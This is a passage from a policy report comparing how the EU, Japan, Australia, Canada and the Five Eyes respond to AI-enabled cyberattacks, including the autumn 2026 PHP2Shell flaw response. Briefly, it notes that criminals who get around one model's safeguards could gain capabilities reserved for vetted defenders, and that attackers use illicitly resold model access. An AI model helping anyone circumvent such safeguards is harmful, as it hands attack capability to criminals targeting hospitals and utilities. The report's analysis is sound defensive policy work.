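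The maker files each report once, on ENISA's platform. The report goes to ENISA and to the national incident response team in the country where the maker is based, and that team passes it to its counterparts wherever in the EU the product is sold. The first team may hold a report back in exceptional circumstances, under conditions the Commission has set out in a separate regulation. The platform was working by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Most important for the hospital, the Act also requires the maker to tell affected users about the flaw and how to reduce the risk.

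The US approach is voluntary, and it also deals with a different set of flaws.

| | EU reporting duty | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers, and in some cases organizations that support open-source projects | Anyone who chooses to |
| Which flaws | Those that attackers are already exploiting | Those that people have found with AI |
| Deadline | 24 hours for the first warning | None |
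| Penalty | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | None |
| Who receives the information | ENISA and national response teams | Software makers, system operators and federal agencies |
| Help with repairs | None | Engineers from government and industry |

A manufacturer that fears losing customers has little reason to tell Gold Eagle about an embarrassing flaw, but in Europe the law requires it to report a flaw that attackers are using. The requirement also applies to American companies that sell there, so a French response team could learn about an exploited flaw in an American product before CISA does.

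The duty also has weaknesses. The time limit for reporting starts only when the maker learns that a flaw is being exploited, so a company that does not look for attacks on its products has less to report. The Act's fines do not apply until December 2027. And a maker does not have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, such as one a bank's AI model has just found, though it may do so voluntarily.

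If Gold Eagle works, it would deal with such a flaw before an attack, while the European system reacts to attacks that have begun. A warning at that stage can still be useful, but attackers now often exploit a flaw before a patch exists, when most users can only switch off the affected feature.

ENISA's platform, like Gold Eagle's, is an attractive target for spies and criminals, though ENISA says it has security measures to protect confidentiality. A flaw that one gang is already exploiting is less secret than an undiscovered one, but many other gangs could still use it.

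### Other EU laws that AI has made more pressing

From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers to design products securely, ship them without known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. These requirements will mostly apply to products that reach the market after that date, so they will do little for a water company whose control equipment is 20 years old. In the United States, CISA asked companies to sign voluntary secure-by-design principles that cover some of the same points.

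Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to the organizations that use the products. It requires operators in 18 sectors, including hospitals and water companies, to manage their cyber risks. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. In July 2026 the European Commission was still urging them to do so in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An operator not yet covered by the directive has no stronger duty to install a patch than a hospital in Ohio does.

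The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, pays for shared services. Its European Cybersecurity Alert System is a network of national and cross-border hubs that collect and exchange information about threats, partly using AI. A cross-border hub that detects the same intruder in two countries can warn the others it covers. The Act also created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies that the EU pays in advance to help with large incidents. The Commission gave ENISA €36 million over three years to run the Reserve.

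Member states can convert unused Reserve services into preventive work. The European Commission encourages them to use this option for vulnerability scanning, automated penetration testing and advice on patching. The EU would then pay for outside experts to help a hospital before an attack. Neither the AI Action Plan nor Executive Order 14409 has funded such help. But €36 million over three years, for more than two dozen countries, would not cover many hospitals.

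The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including misuse for hacking. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request access to a model to evaluate it, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. In the United States, the equivalent review is officially voluntary. The Commission's powers could delay the release of a dangerous model in Europe, but they do not give defenders early access to it.

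The Commission has also proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 act. It would reform ENISA, product certification and the handling of supply-chain risks, according to Digital Watch's *Cybersecurity reform in the EU advances through Spain consultation*. The new act is general cyber law and was still a proposal in June 2026.

### The EU's plan for AI and cybersecurity

The plan the Commission published on 7 July 2026 is the EU's closest counterpart to the cyber passages of the US AI Action Plan. It creates no new legal obligations and proposes no legislation, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* points out. The table lists the plan's nine key actions.

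| Action | Lead | Due |
|---|---|---|
| An EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| A blueprint for access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities | Commission, with ENISA | End of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI in cyber defense | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work | ENISA | From mid-2026 |
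| Vulnerability management that can cope with AI | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From mid-2026 |
| A pilot campaign to fix critical open-source software | ENISA | End of 2026 |
| A Grand Challenge on AI for repairing flaws | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre | End of 2026 |
| Access to public computing power for cyber defense | Commission and member states | No date |
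| Training in the use of AI for security staff | Commission, member states and industry | End of 2026 |

Six of the nine European actions would help defenders use AI: the blueprint, the testing platform, the open-source campaign, the Grand Challenge, the computing power and the training. Most of the eight actions in the US AI Action Plan protect AI systems instead. Eight of the European actions have a date, while none of the American ones did. The Commission had a year longer to plan and had seen what Claude Mythos Preview could do.

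#### Who gets the strongest models

The blueprint would explain how AI developers can give European organizations access to the models that are best at hacking. The European Commission complains that access often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". It wants the blueprint to set security conditions and criteria for different kinds of organization, such as public authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers. If the Commission publishes useful criteria, a European hospital could at least find out what would qualify it for access, which American hospitals cannot do now.

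The blueprint will be guidance and will put no new obligations on developers. An American company or the US government could still refuse access to a hospital that met every criterion. The Commission plans contingency measures in case a developer or foreign authority suddenly withdraws a model, and it may explore buying access jointly with member states.

The testing platform would let operators try AI tools on simulated systems before using them on real ones. This addresses a fear about AI agents, because a mistake on a simulated hospital ward does no harm. However, participants will have to supply their own model access and tools and pay their own costs, which a large electricity company can do but a small hospital probably cannot.

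#### Repairing open-source software

The open-source campaign more directly addresses the problem of the two volunteers who maintain a document-preview program. ENISA would match such projects with sponsors, which could be governments, infrastructure operators or software makers. A sponsor might lend the volunteers a skilled engineer, or an AI model and the tools to use it. Participation is voluntary. ENISA also plans a catalog of AI-powered services for fixing flaws in open-source code.

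The Commission cites figures from the security company Black Duck, which found open-source software in 98% of codebases. It also reported that, on average, about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure industries contain a high-risk or critical vulnerability. For healthcare, the figure was 88%. Black Duck sells tools for finding such vulnerabilities, and attackers cannot reach every flaw in a codebase.

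The Grand Challenge aims to address the repair problem with technology. The European Commission argues that AI has become better at finding flaws than at fixing them, creating "a structural imbalance to the advantage of the attackers". It wants companies, researchers, infrastructure operators and open-source communities to develop an AI system that helps security teams through the whole repair process, and then to test it in realistic conditions. Unlike the tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a system that covered the whole process could also help with the hospital's part, such as working out which machines need an update and whether the update will break anything.

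The European Commission recognizes that securing infrastructure takes more than producing patches and that "the greater challenge lies in applying them". Its response is weak. It tells operators to patch faster and asks member states to work on the bottleneck through existing networks, with ENISA's support, but none of its key actions pays for installing patches.

#### Money and results

The nine actions have no budgets of their own. The EU is spending €200 million through two existing programs, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, by 2027, when its current long-term budget ends. The money covers research on AI for cyber defense and the security of AI, but the European Commission does not say how much goes to each. Three research projects, on subjects including attack detection and "self-healing" systems, should start at the end of 2026. The EU also plans to invest €100 million in young defense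 technology companies, some of which may work on cyber defense or AI.

ENISA published recommendations on machine-speed attacks on the same day as the Commission's plan, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026). The recommendations are for national authorities, EU policymakers and people who work in cyber defense, and ENISA said it would refine and expand them.

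The blueprint may be close to its deadline. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary last updated on 24 November, still described the blueprint as something the Commission would develop. As of early December, the other actions due by the end of 2026 were not yet late.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

European officials had a practical reason to want rules on access. Euronews (2026) reported in July that ENISA first got restricted use of Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, after intense lobbying by Brussels. This was presumably the earlier Mythos Preview. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA received the newer Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners. An EU spokesman said in AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after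 Anthropic grants access* (2026) that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Despite the three-month wait, ENISA had Mythos 5 several months before criminals could download an equally capable model, if Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models is right. But a European hospital would benefit only if ENISA's tests led to a patch or a specific warning.

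In the longer term, the Commission wants Europe to build its own models. It has awarded computing time to a consortium that is developing an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. It estimates that European frontier AI would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors, and warns that Europe otherwise remains dependent on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". That fear is reasonable after the US export controls in June. But even if the money were available now, European hospitals would depend on American or Chinese models for years.

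### Japan's active cyber defense

Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defense law in May 2025 that lets the state act against the machines attackers use. Suppose a foreign group breaks into a Japanese hospital's network through a rented server in a third country. Under the full system, the government would collect data from telecommunications companies about traffic that crosses Japan's borders. It would search this data for signs of the attack, such as the internet addresses involved, without reading the contents of messages. Once it had identified the server, the police or the military could break in and disable it. An independent commission oversees this work and normally has to approve such an operation in advance.

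Japan is introducing its active cyberdefense system in stages. The government put the program into operation on 1 October 2026 to stop major attacks preemptively, Tuoi Tre News reported in *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). From the same day, designated infrastructure operators had to notify the government about the systems the law covers and report certain incidents. They have six months to send the first notification for systems they already run. The powers to collect and use communications data start only on 23 November 2027, according to *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a study by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence.

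Until then, officials will have to find hostile servers mainly through reports from victims and tips from companies and allies, which makes the new reporting duty more important. Recorded Future expects the main constraint to be whether Japan can connect clues from victims, foreign subsidiaries, suppliers and hosting companies quickly enough to recognize a campaign and warn others. AI should be good at this kind of matching, but the law does not depend on it.

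The law was not written for advanced AI, which could both strengthen and weaken it. An attacker who loses a server can rent another within minutes, and an AI agent could rebuild the tools on it with little human effort. Disabling a server would then delay the attack on the hospital by some hours. That delay still helps if the hospital uses it to fix the vulnerability, and the attacker has to pay for the next server.

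Japan's law mainly binds the organizations that run essential services, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds the maker of the document server. Recorded Future expects that suppliers will also get requests to fix their products under the Japanese law, and that telecommunications companies may have to assist the government.

### Japan's response to AI attacks

Japan introduced two more measures in 2026. One was a basic policy that the government adopted on 31 July to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect threats early, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection* (2026). The policy covers cybersecurity in general.

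The second measure is specifically about AI. In October, after a sudden wave of breaches, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an emergency meeting of ministers that Japan would draft a package of measures and join international efforts to identify the attackers (Japan Today, *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*). The government announced the package in early November. It includes AI and "cyber rescue teams" (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). It is worth $63 million and covers better threat intelligence, faster incident response and an AI-powered team to test for vulnerabilities (Ofonagoro, *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026).

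Japan's sum is well under half of what Britain announced in October for its Shield and NERV Centre, but Japan's mix of measures may suit small organizations better. An AI-powered testing team would find weaknesses, as NERV should, and a rescue team could bring people who know how to deal with them. How much this helps a small hospital would depend largely on whether it could call the rescue team before an attack as well as after one. A month after the announcement, it is too early to expect results.

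### Australia and Canada

Australia's current strategy, published in November 2023, runs to 2030 and came with A$586.9 million in new money, or about A$84 million a year if spread evenly. It has six policy areas called "cyber shields", one of which covers sharing information about threats and blocking them on a large scale. Britain's similarly named National Cyber Shield is a technical system.

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 also requires a business with a yearly turnover above A$3 million to tell the government within 72 hours if it pays a ransom after a cyberattack. Operators of critical infrastructure have the same duty. The reports show officials who paid attackers and how much, but they come too late to protect the company that paid.

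Canada published its National Cyber Security Strategy in February 2025, with C$37.8 million in funding over six years, or about C$6.3 million a year. That is much less than Australia's funding, but the two figures are hard to compare because neither includes the regular budgets of the intelligence agencies that do much of each country's cyber defense.

Both strategies are general cyber policy, and both governments wrote them before any AI model could get through a simulated company network without help. Each country has also set up an AI safety institute to study the risks of advanced models. Canada opened its in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Australia announced its own a year later.

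Australia's cyber agency also helped write the December 2025 principles for AI in industrial control systems. A water company in Australia or Canada, for example, can consult them when deciding whether to use AI to help run its pumps.

### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber agencies issued a joint call to action on frontier AI. They said the technology was about to greatly increase attackers' abilities and that organizations needed to act urgently, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). The agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

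In NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, a notice from New Zealand's cyber agency, the agencies asked leaders of organizations to understand their risks and who is accountable for them, put basic security first, give their security chiefs authority and resources, and keep up with changing threats and advice. The agencies also described AI as a powerful tool for defense, but none of the four requests is to adopt it.

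This advice is good, though most of it already applied in 2015. It is mainly useful to security chiefs, who can show it to boards that have refused to fund backups. In Canada, *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat "crises"* (Nichols, 2026) reported it as a plea to strengthen defenses before an incident becomes a major operational and financial problem. The call is not binding and comes with no funding, so it does little for a hospital that knows its defenses are weak but cannot afford better ones.

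The timing was awkward, because the US ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's two newest models was only ten days old.

### Do the allies share models and flaws?

Allied agencies seem to get access to models mostly by dealing with developers individually. New Zealand's agency says it is "accessing frontier AI models" and working with their providers to advise the country's organizations. ENISA negotiated with Anthropic, and Britain's AISI tests models under its own arrangements. A small country may benefit from this approach if a company favors it, but access isn't guaranteed, and agencies may repeat tests that others have already run.

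The most developed joint work is on testing. AISI coordinates the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which the EU's AI Office and government institutes from several countries, including Japan, Canada and Australia, compare methods for evaluating advanced models. If the institutes agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, one country's result can serve as a warning to the others, even those without access to the model.

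Sharing information about security flaws works best inside the EU. Once a maker reports an exploited flaw, national teams in the other EU countries where the maker sells the product normally hear about it without delay, even if the maker would not have told them. The EU's reporting platform has no comparable role for flaws that an AI model has found but nobody has exploited, which still go through ordinary disclosure.

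Arrangements between Europe and the United States are looser. In July, the European Commission promised to make EU, national and global vulnerability databases work better together, but it named no American partner, and Gold Eagle did not launch until a week later. The July guidance on coordinated disclosure from American, Japanese and Dutch agencies helps Japanese and American companies follow the same steps when they find flaws in each other's products, but it does not provide a system for warning them.

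Without a common system, Gold Eagle, ENISA and NERV might each send the same report to the same two volunteers. The Commission seems aware of the wider problem. It has invited the other members of the G7, a group of large democracies that includes the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, to help secure open-source software and adapt vulnerability handling to AI. It also wants the G7 to cooperate on standards for evaluating models.

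In 2025 the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, published a statement on how AI could affect the cybersecurity of the financial system. The statement aimed to raise awareness and did not set rules for banks.

The EU's plans are less developed on NATO's role in AI-enabled defense. The European Commission intends to strengthen its exchanges with the alliance on frontier AI, partly through a NATO center of excellence on AI that had not yet opened in July. NATO countries already have a suitable place to try out defensive agents in Locked Shields, a yearly exercise run by a NATO-accredited center in Estonia, where national teams defend simulated power grids and other systems against live attacks. AISI's tests on cyber ranges had no human defenders, so an exercise with skilled teams on both sides could better show how much AI helps each side.

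## How did these arrangements hold up in the attacks of autumn 2026?

Attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the new programs played little visible part in stopping them. The biggest emergency came in October, when two serious flaws in the programming language PHP became public before a patch was ready. Companies using AI had reported the problem ten weeks earlier. Governments mostly responded by issuing warnings and taking their own websites offline.

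### What the official figures count

On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Of the three official reports, this one is the most directly about AI but the hardest to check. "Marked" could mean a rise of a third or a tripling, and the NCSC can only assess attacks that it or the victims notice.

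Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. The PHP flaws cannot explain the jump, because they became public only on 20 October. Many of the intruders are suspected of using AI, but this is unconfirmed, and the regulator counts breaches whether or not AI was involved. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could also produce hundreds of reports.

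On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is evidence of whom the attackers are targeting, but it is little evidence of how often they succeed, because a campaign can probe many organizations without getting into any of them.

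None of this shows what share of attacks depended on AI. A hospital that finds an intruder on its document server usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent issued the commands. Investigators may infer AI use from the speed of the attack or from code left behind. The developer of a closed model can check its own logs, but nobody has such logs for an open model running on a criminal's computer, so some AI use must go unnoticed. Companies may also blame AI wrongly, since that is less embarrassing than admitting they missed an old patch. The three reports draw on different evidence and roughly agree on the timing, so the rise is probably real, but its size outside Japan is unclear.

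### Who found the PHP flaws

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

A human developer found the first sign of one of the flaws in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The developer was fixing another problem, found by an outside audit that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had funded. Nobody knew of a practical way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. PHP's security team, made up of volunteers and staff, decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation now calls "a structural failure".

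*How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Patch the Planet program gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that the company otherwise restricts. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP under the program on 30 July and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. OpenAI said Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to help identify one of the flaws, according to *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (EconoTimes, 2026). *US Urges Fix for Widely Used Software After Critical Alerts* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Wiz wrote that a single researcher had done in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months.

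*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. That seems right as far as anyone knows, although people were already worried about one of the flaws, and AI mainly proved how dangerous it was.

The patch still took 71 days from Calif's report, although it was the foundation's top priority throughout and staff eventually worked around the clock and through weekends. PHP's security team had also worked through more than 100 reports since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The earlier calculation about head starts assumed 15 days, which looks very optimistic for software this central.

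### The leak

The developers planned to publish the patch on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online, and the developers moved the release up to the 21st. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

Early on the 21st, the foundation says, Chainguard released software containing the fix before everyone else had it. Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update at the agreed time. The early release meant attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard also runs Athena, one of the industry projects meant to make this kind of coordination work. The company did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

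The official patch came out at 13:40 UTC. Many administrators then depended on one volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who turns PHP's source code into packages they can install across large numbers of servers. "If I was not available, it would take more time," Surý told The Atlantic, as quoted in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

### How fast attackers moved

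Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak. On 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them against a honeypot, a decoy server researchers set up to attract attackers. Amazon did not know where the attacker got the information or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Once the flaws became public, the internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Security Flaws Prompt Temporary Shutdowns Across Several Countries* (2026).

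For several days, none of these attempts is known to have succeeded. In *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026), a researcher at the security company watchTowr said that attackers were using tools they had written with AI, but that nobody had yet got in. Two large security companies reported successful attacks and then retracted the claims. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported on 27 October that the first confirmed success was against a honeypot run by the AI company Perplexity.

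*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes attacks on targets in four countries that compromised 24 firewalls. In what appears to be the same campaign, a suspected China-linked group used an AI-assisted attack to take full control of 25 servers (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). Attackers also obtained scrambled passwords and login secrets at a European government body, and there were signs that they had used an AI agent (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026).

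The table counts days from the release of the patch.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | -71 | Calif and OpenAI report the problem to PHP's developers |
| 17 October | -4 | Amazon's honeypot records an attempt |
| 20 October | -1 | The flaws' catalog numbers leak |
| 21 October | 0 | The developers release the patch |
| 26 October | 5 | CISA lists the flaws as exploited and sets a deadline for federal agencies |
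| 27 October | 6 | First report of a confirmed success, against a honeypot |
| 28 October | 7 | Reports of a breach at a US government-linked network |
| 29 October | 8 | CISA's deadline |
| 19 November | 29 | Reports of seven more critical PHP patches, one for an incomplete PHP2Shell fix |
| 3 December | 43 | An organization that takes the average time in Verizon's data installs the October patch |

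Attackers were slower than many people feared. No attack is so far known to have succeeded within three days of the patch, although on the day of its release *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a researcher who said that with AI, exploitation "may happen instantly". On 21 October, CISA urged everyone to patch at once, but it set no deadline for federal agencies until it listed the flaws five days later. By that deadline, attackers had broken into a government-linked network. Agencies that waited for the order were therefore exposed for longer than the headline figure of three days.

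By 27 October, operators had updated more than 10 million of the 42 million internet-facing PHP services, about a quarter in six days, according to figures from the scanning company Censys reported in Greig (2026), *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. However, Cisco's threat researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. PHP's developers fully support only recent versions. They supplied limited fixes for three older ones, but operators can apply these only to servers they know exist. Operators who had patched quickly had to update again in November, when the developers corrected the incomplete fix, as reported in Arghire (2026), *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

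### What the public bodies did

PHP2Shell was close to an ideal case for Gold Eagle because several teams had used AI to find the same problem in widely used open-source software, and the developers were short of people. Gold Eagle had existed for four weeks when Calif made its report, but it does not appear to have had any public role. Claims Journal reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director coordinated the response with CISA, the NSA, the FBI and others, while officials worked with technology companies to get the patch adopted. Gold Eagle may have helped privately, but the administration has not said so.

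The agencies quickly gave simple advice. The NSA and FBI told organizations to update immediately or take systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). The NCSC told organizations to find every system running PHP, check each one for malicious activity and consider disconnecting it until they could fix it.

The EU bodies acted earlier. On the evening of 20 October, CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, issued *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), advising organizations to prepare for the patch and consider isolating systems they could not patch at once. ENISA, the European Commission, Europol and the national response teams also issued warnings. The EU's new reporting duty was not much use here, because no exploitation of the flaws is known for most of the ten weeks before the patch.

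Finland's government said it was taking all its public-facing internet services offline as a precaution. Dutch national and local government sites went down too, including those of more than 100 municipalities, provinces and water boards that used the same supplier. The Dutch cyber agency's website was also unreachable that afternoon. Public bodies in Japan, Brazil and Australia also suspended some services.

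Disconnecting a website is crude, but it works even when no patch exists, and it probably prevented some break-ins. Luxembourg's cyber risk unit later praised the "swift response" there, according to Chronicle.lu's *CERC Welcomes ‘Swift Response’ Following Discovery of PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). A council can manage without its website for a day, but a hospital that runs its document server on PHP would find it much harder to take that server offline.

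### Too new, or less important than the basics?

The new programs played a small role, perhaps because they had barely started. Britain announced the money for its Shield and NERV on 24 October, three days after the PHP patch. Japan's program had been running for three weeks, without its main powers to collect data. If so, the autumn attacks provide little evidence about whether the programs will work.

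These arrangements might have helped against PHP2Shell. An engineer on loan in 2024 might have helped the team finish its stalled fix. NERV could have told British organizations about PHP servers they had forgotten. Forgotten servers are the main difficulty, according to Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify, who told Greig that the question was "do you know where all your PHP is running?" An organization that does know can update in an afternoon.

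The NCSC's report on the autumn attacks supports a different explanation. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This is credible partly because the NCSC is also building the Shield, which gives it a reason to stress the need for new technology instead. If the NCSC is right, a hospital would gain more from prompt updates and a second login check than from a national network of AI agents.

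The finding is limited because the NCSC cannot assess attacks that nobody detected, and the best attackers are the least likely to be in its sample. Ordinary practice also requires staff that many small operators lack, and it would not have provided a PHP patch on 20 October.

On present evidence, the NCSC's explanation fits the general rise in attacks better, but PHP2Shell shows that a few jobs need a well-run coordinator. The two also overlap, because a new program could pay for basic security. The Sovereign Tech Agency's audit, which was ordinary public spending on maintenance, produced the first warning about PHP two years before the emergency.

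Better data could settle much of this, especially a sample of the autumn's breaches showing how each intruder got in and how long a patch had been available, if one existed. If most victims had ignored a patch for more than a month or had no second login check, basic security measures matter most. Faster warnings and automated defenses would deserve more of the money if most victims fell to flaws that were only days old. Japan's regulator could start with its 830 reports and also say how many came from the same few suppliers.

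Governments could test the programs by comparing similar organizations inside and outside them. For example, Censys's scans might show whether federal agencies under CISA's deadline patched PHP sooner than state agencies that CISA had only advised to do so. Gold Eagle could publish the date it learned of the PHP flaws, if it learned of them before the public did.

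## Do the plans favor defenders over attackers, or only add defenses?

The plans mostly add defenses. The US early-access framework is the clearest government attempt to give defenders an AI capability before attackers have it, but that advantage is temporary. Patching flaws found with AI can bring a lasting advantage, but only on machines whose owners install the patches. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 focuses mostly on going after attackers. Such operations often depend on unfixed flaws, so they can work against Gold Eagle.

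### What governments say about the balance

American officials write about staying ahead of attackers but rarely about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In the AI Action Plan, the White House predicted that AI would become more useful for both offense and defense but did not say which would gain more. Executive Order 14409 states a policy of hardening government and private systems against outside threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. At the launch of Gold Eagle, the White House promised to use AI to "continue advancing faster than adversaries". The word "continue" implies that defenders were already moving faster.

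European officials and some former American officials have been blunter. The European Commission wrote in July that AI favors attackers because it is better at finding flaws than at fixing them, and the NCSC's Dave Chismon has argued that AI favors attackers for now. Rob Joyce (2026), a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* that AI's ability to find flaws would "rewrite the offense-defense balance".

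A government that considers the balance between attackers and defenders has to measure more than how many defenders it equips. Suppose it gives 500 hospitals an AI tool that finds exposed servers, and a criminal gang buys a similar tool the same week. The government can report 500 hospitals equipped, but they are safer only if they fix the servers before the gang reaches them.

### Four ways to help defenders more

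The table sorts the main measures by how they could help defenders more than attackers.

| Route | Main measures | Do attackers share the benefit? | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier access to models | US early-access framework; planned EU blueprint | No, but neither do most defenders | Until attackers get an equally good model |
| Tools and money for those who lack them | CISA's promised help for small operators; Britain's Shield; Japan's testing team | They can often use similar models, but not the defender's inside knowledge | As long as someone pays for the tools and uses them |
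| Faster patching | Gold Eagle; CISA's patching directive; EU reporting duty and open-source campaign | Yes, until the patch is installed | Permanent for each flaw, on each patched machine |
| Making attack tools harder to get | Developers' safeguards; EU powers over models; prosecutions | No, if the limits spare defenders | Until someone gets around the limits or an open model catches up |

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders "to advantage defenders relative to attackers". He added that other companies had since released open-weight models with cyber capabilities. Such releases usually end the advantage that defenders get from earlier access.

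Anthropic's version of early access is more about who is allowed to use a model with fewer safeguards than about who gets it first. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. A criminal who gets around Fable's safeguards may therefore get much of what vetted defenders have with Mythos. The defenders' head start calculated earlier depends heavily on those safeguards holding.

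A water company and a gang attacking it may use the same AI model, but the company can also give the model a map of the network, the settings of every machine and an administrator's password, which the gang has to discover or steal. The defender keeps this advantage even when an open model is released. However, the gang can let its agents run freely, while the company has to worry that its own agents might shut off the water.

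Governments can also help defenders by giving them legal permission to look for flaws. Laws that expose honest researchers to prosecution do little to stop criminals, so relaxing them mostly helps defenders. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). But any administration can change this policy, and it does not prevent civil lawsuits. A proposed legal defense in Britain would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers, *Policy Pulse* reported in June.

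AI can help defenders patch faster. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and then fixed them. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) that these flaws "will never again be available to attackers." That is true for anyone with an updated browser. Most browsers update themselves, but the hospital's document server does not.

Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first month of work with Mythos, according to FDD (2026). Finding these flaws gives defenders no advantage if a criminal gang uses a model to find the same ones before anyone fixes them.

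Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. It relies on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This may deter some people in the United States, but it will do little about gangs in countries that do not extradite their citizens.

Limits on models can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. The June export controls, for example, cut vetted defenders off from Mythos 5. The US government also wants early control over the strongest closed models, even though its AI Action Plan encourages open-weight ones.

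### The March 2026 cyber strategy

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) is seven pages long and has six pillars. The administration released it on 6 March with an executive order on cybercrime, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026).

| Pillar | Main promises | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
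| Shape adversary behavior | Offensive and defensive operations; incentives for companies to disrupt hackers' networks | Not mentioned |
| Promote common sense regulation | Fewer compliance burdens; action on liability | Not mentioned |
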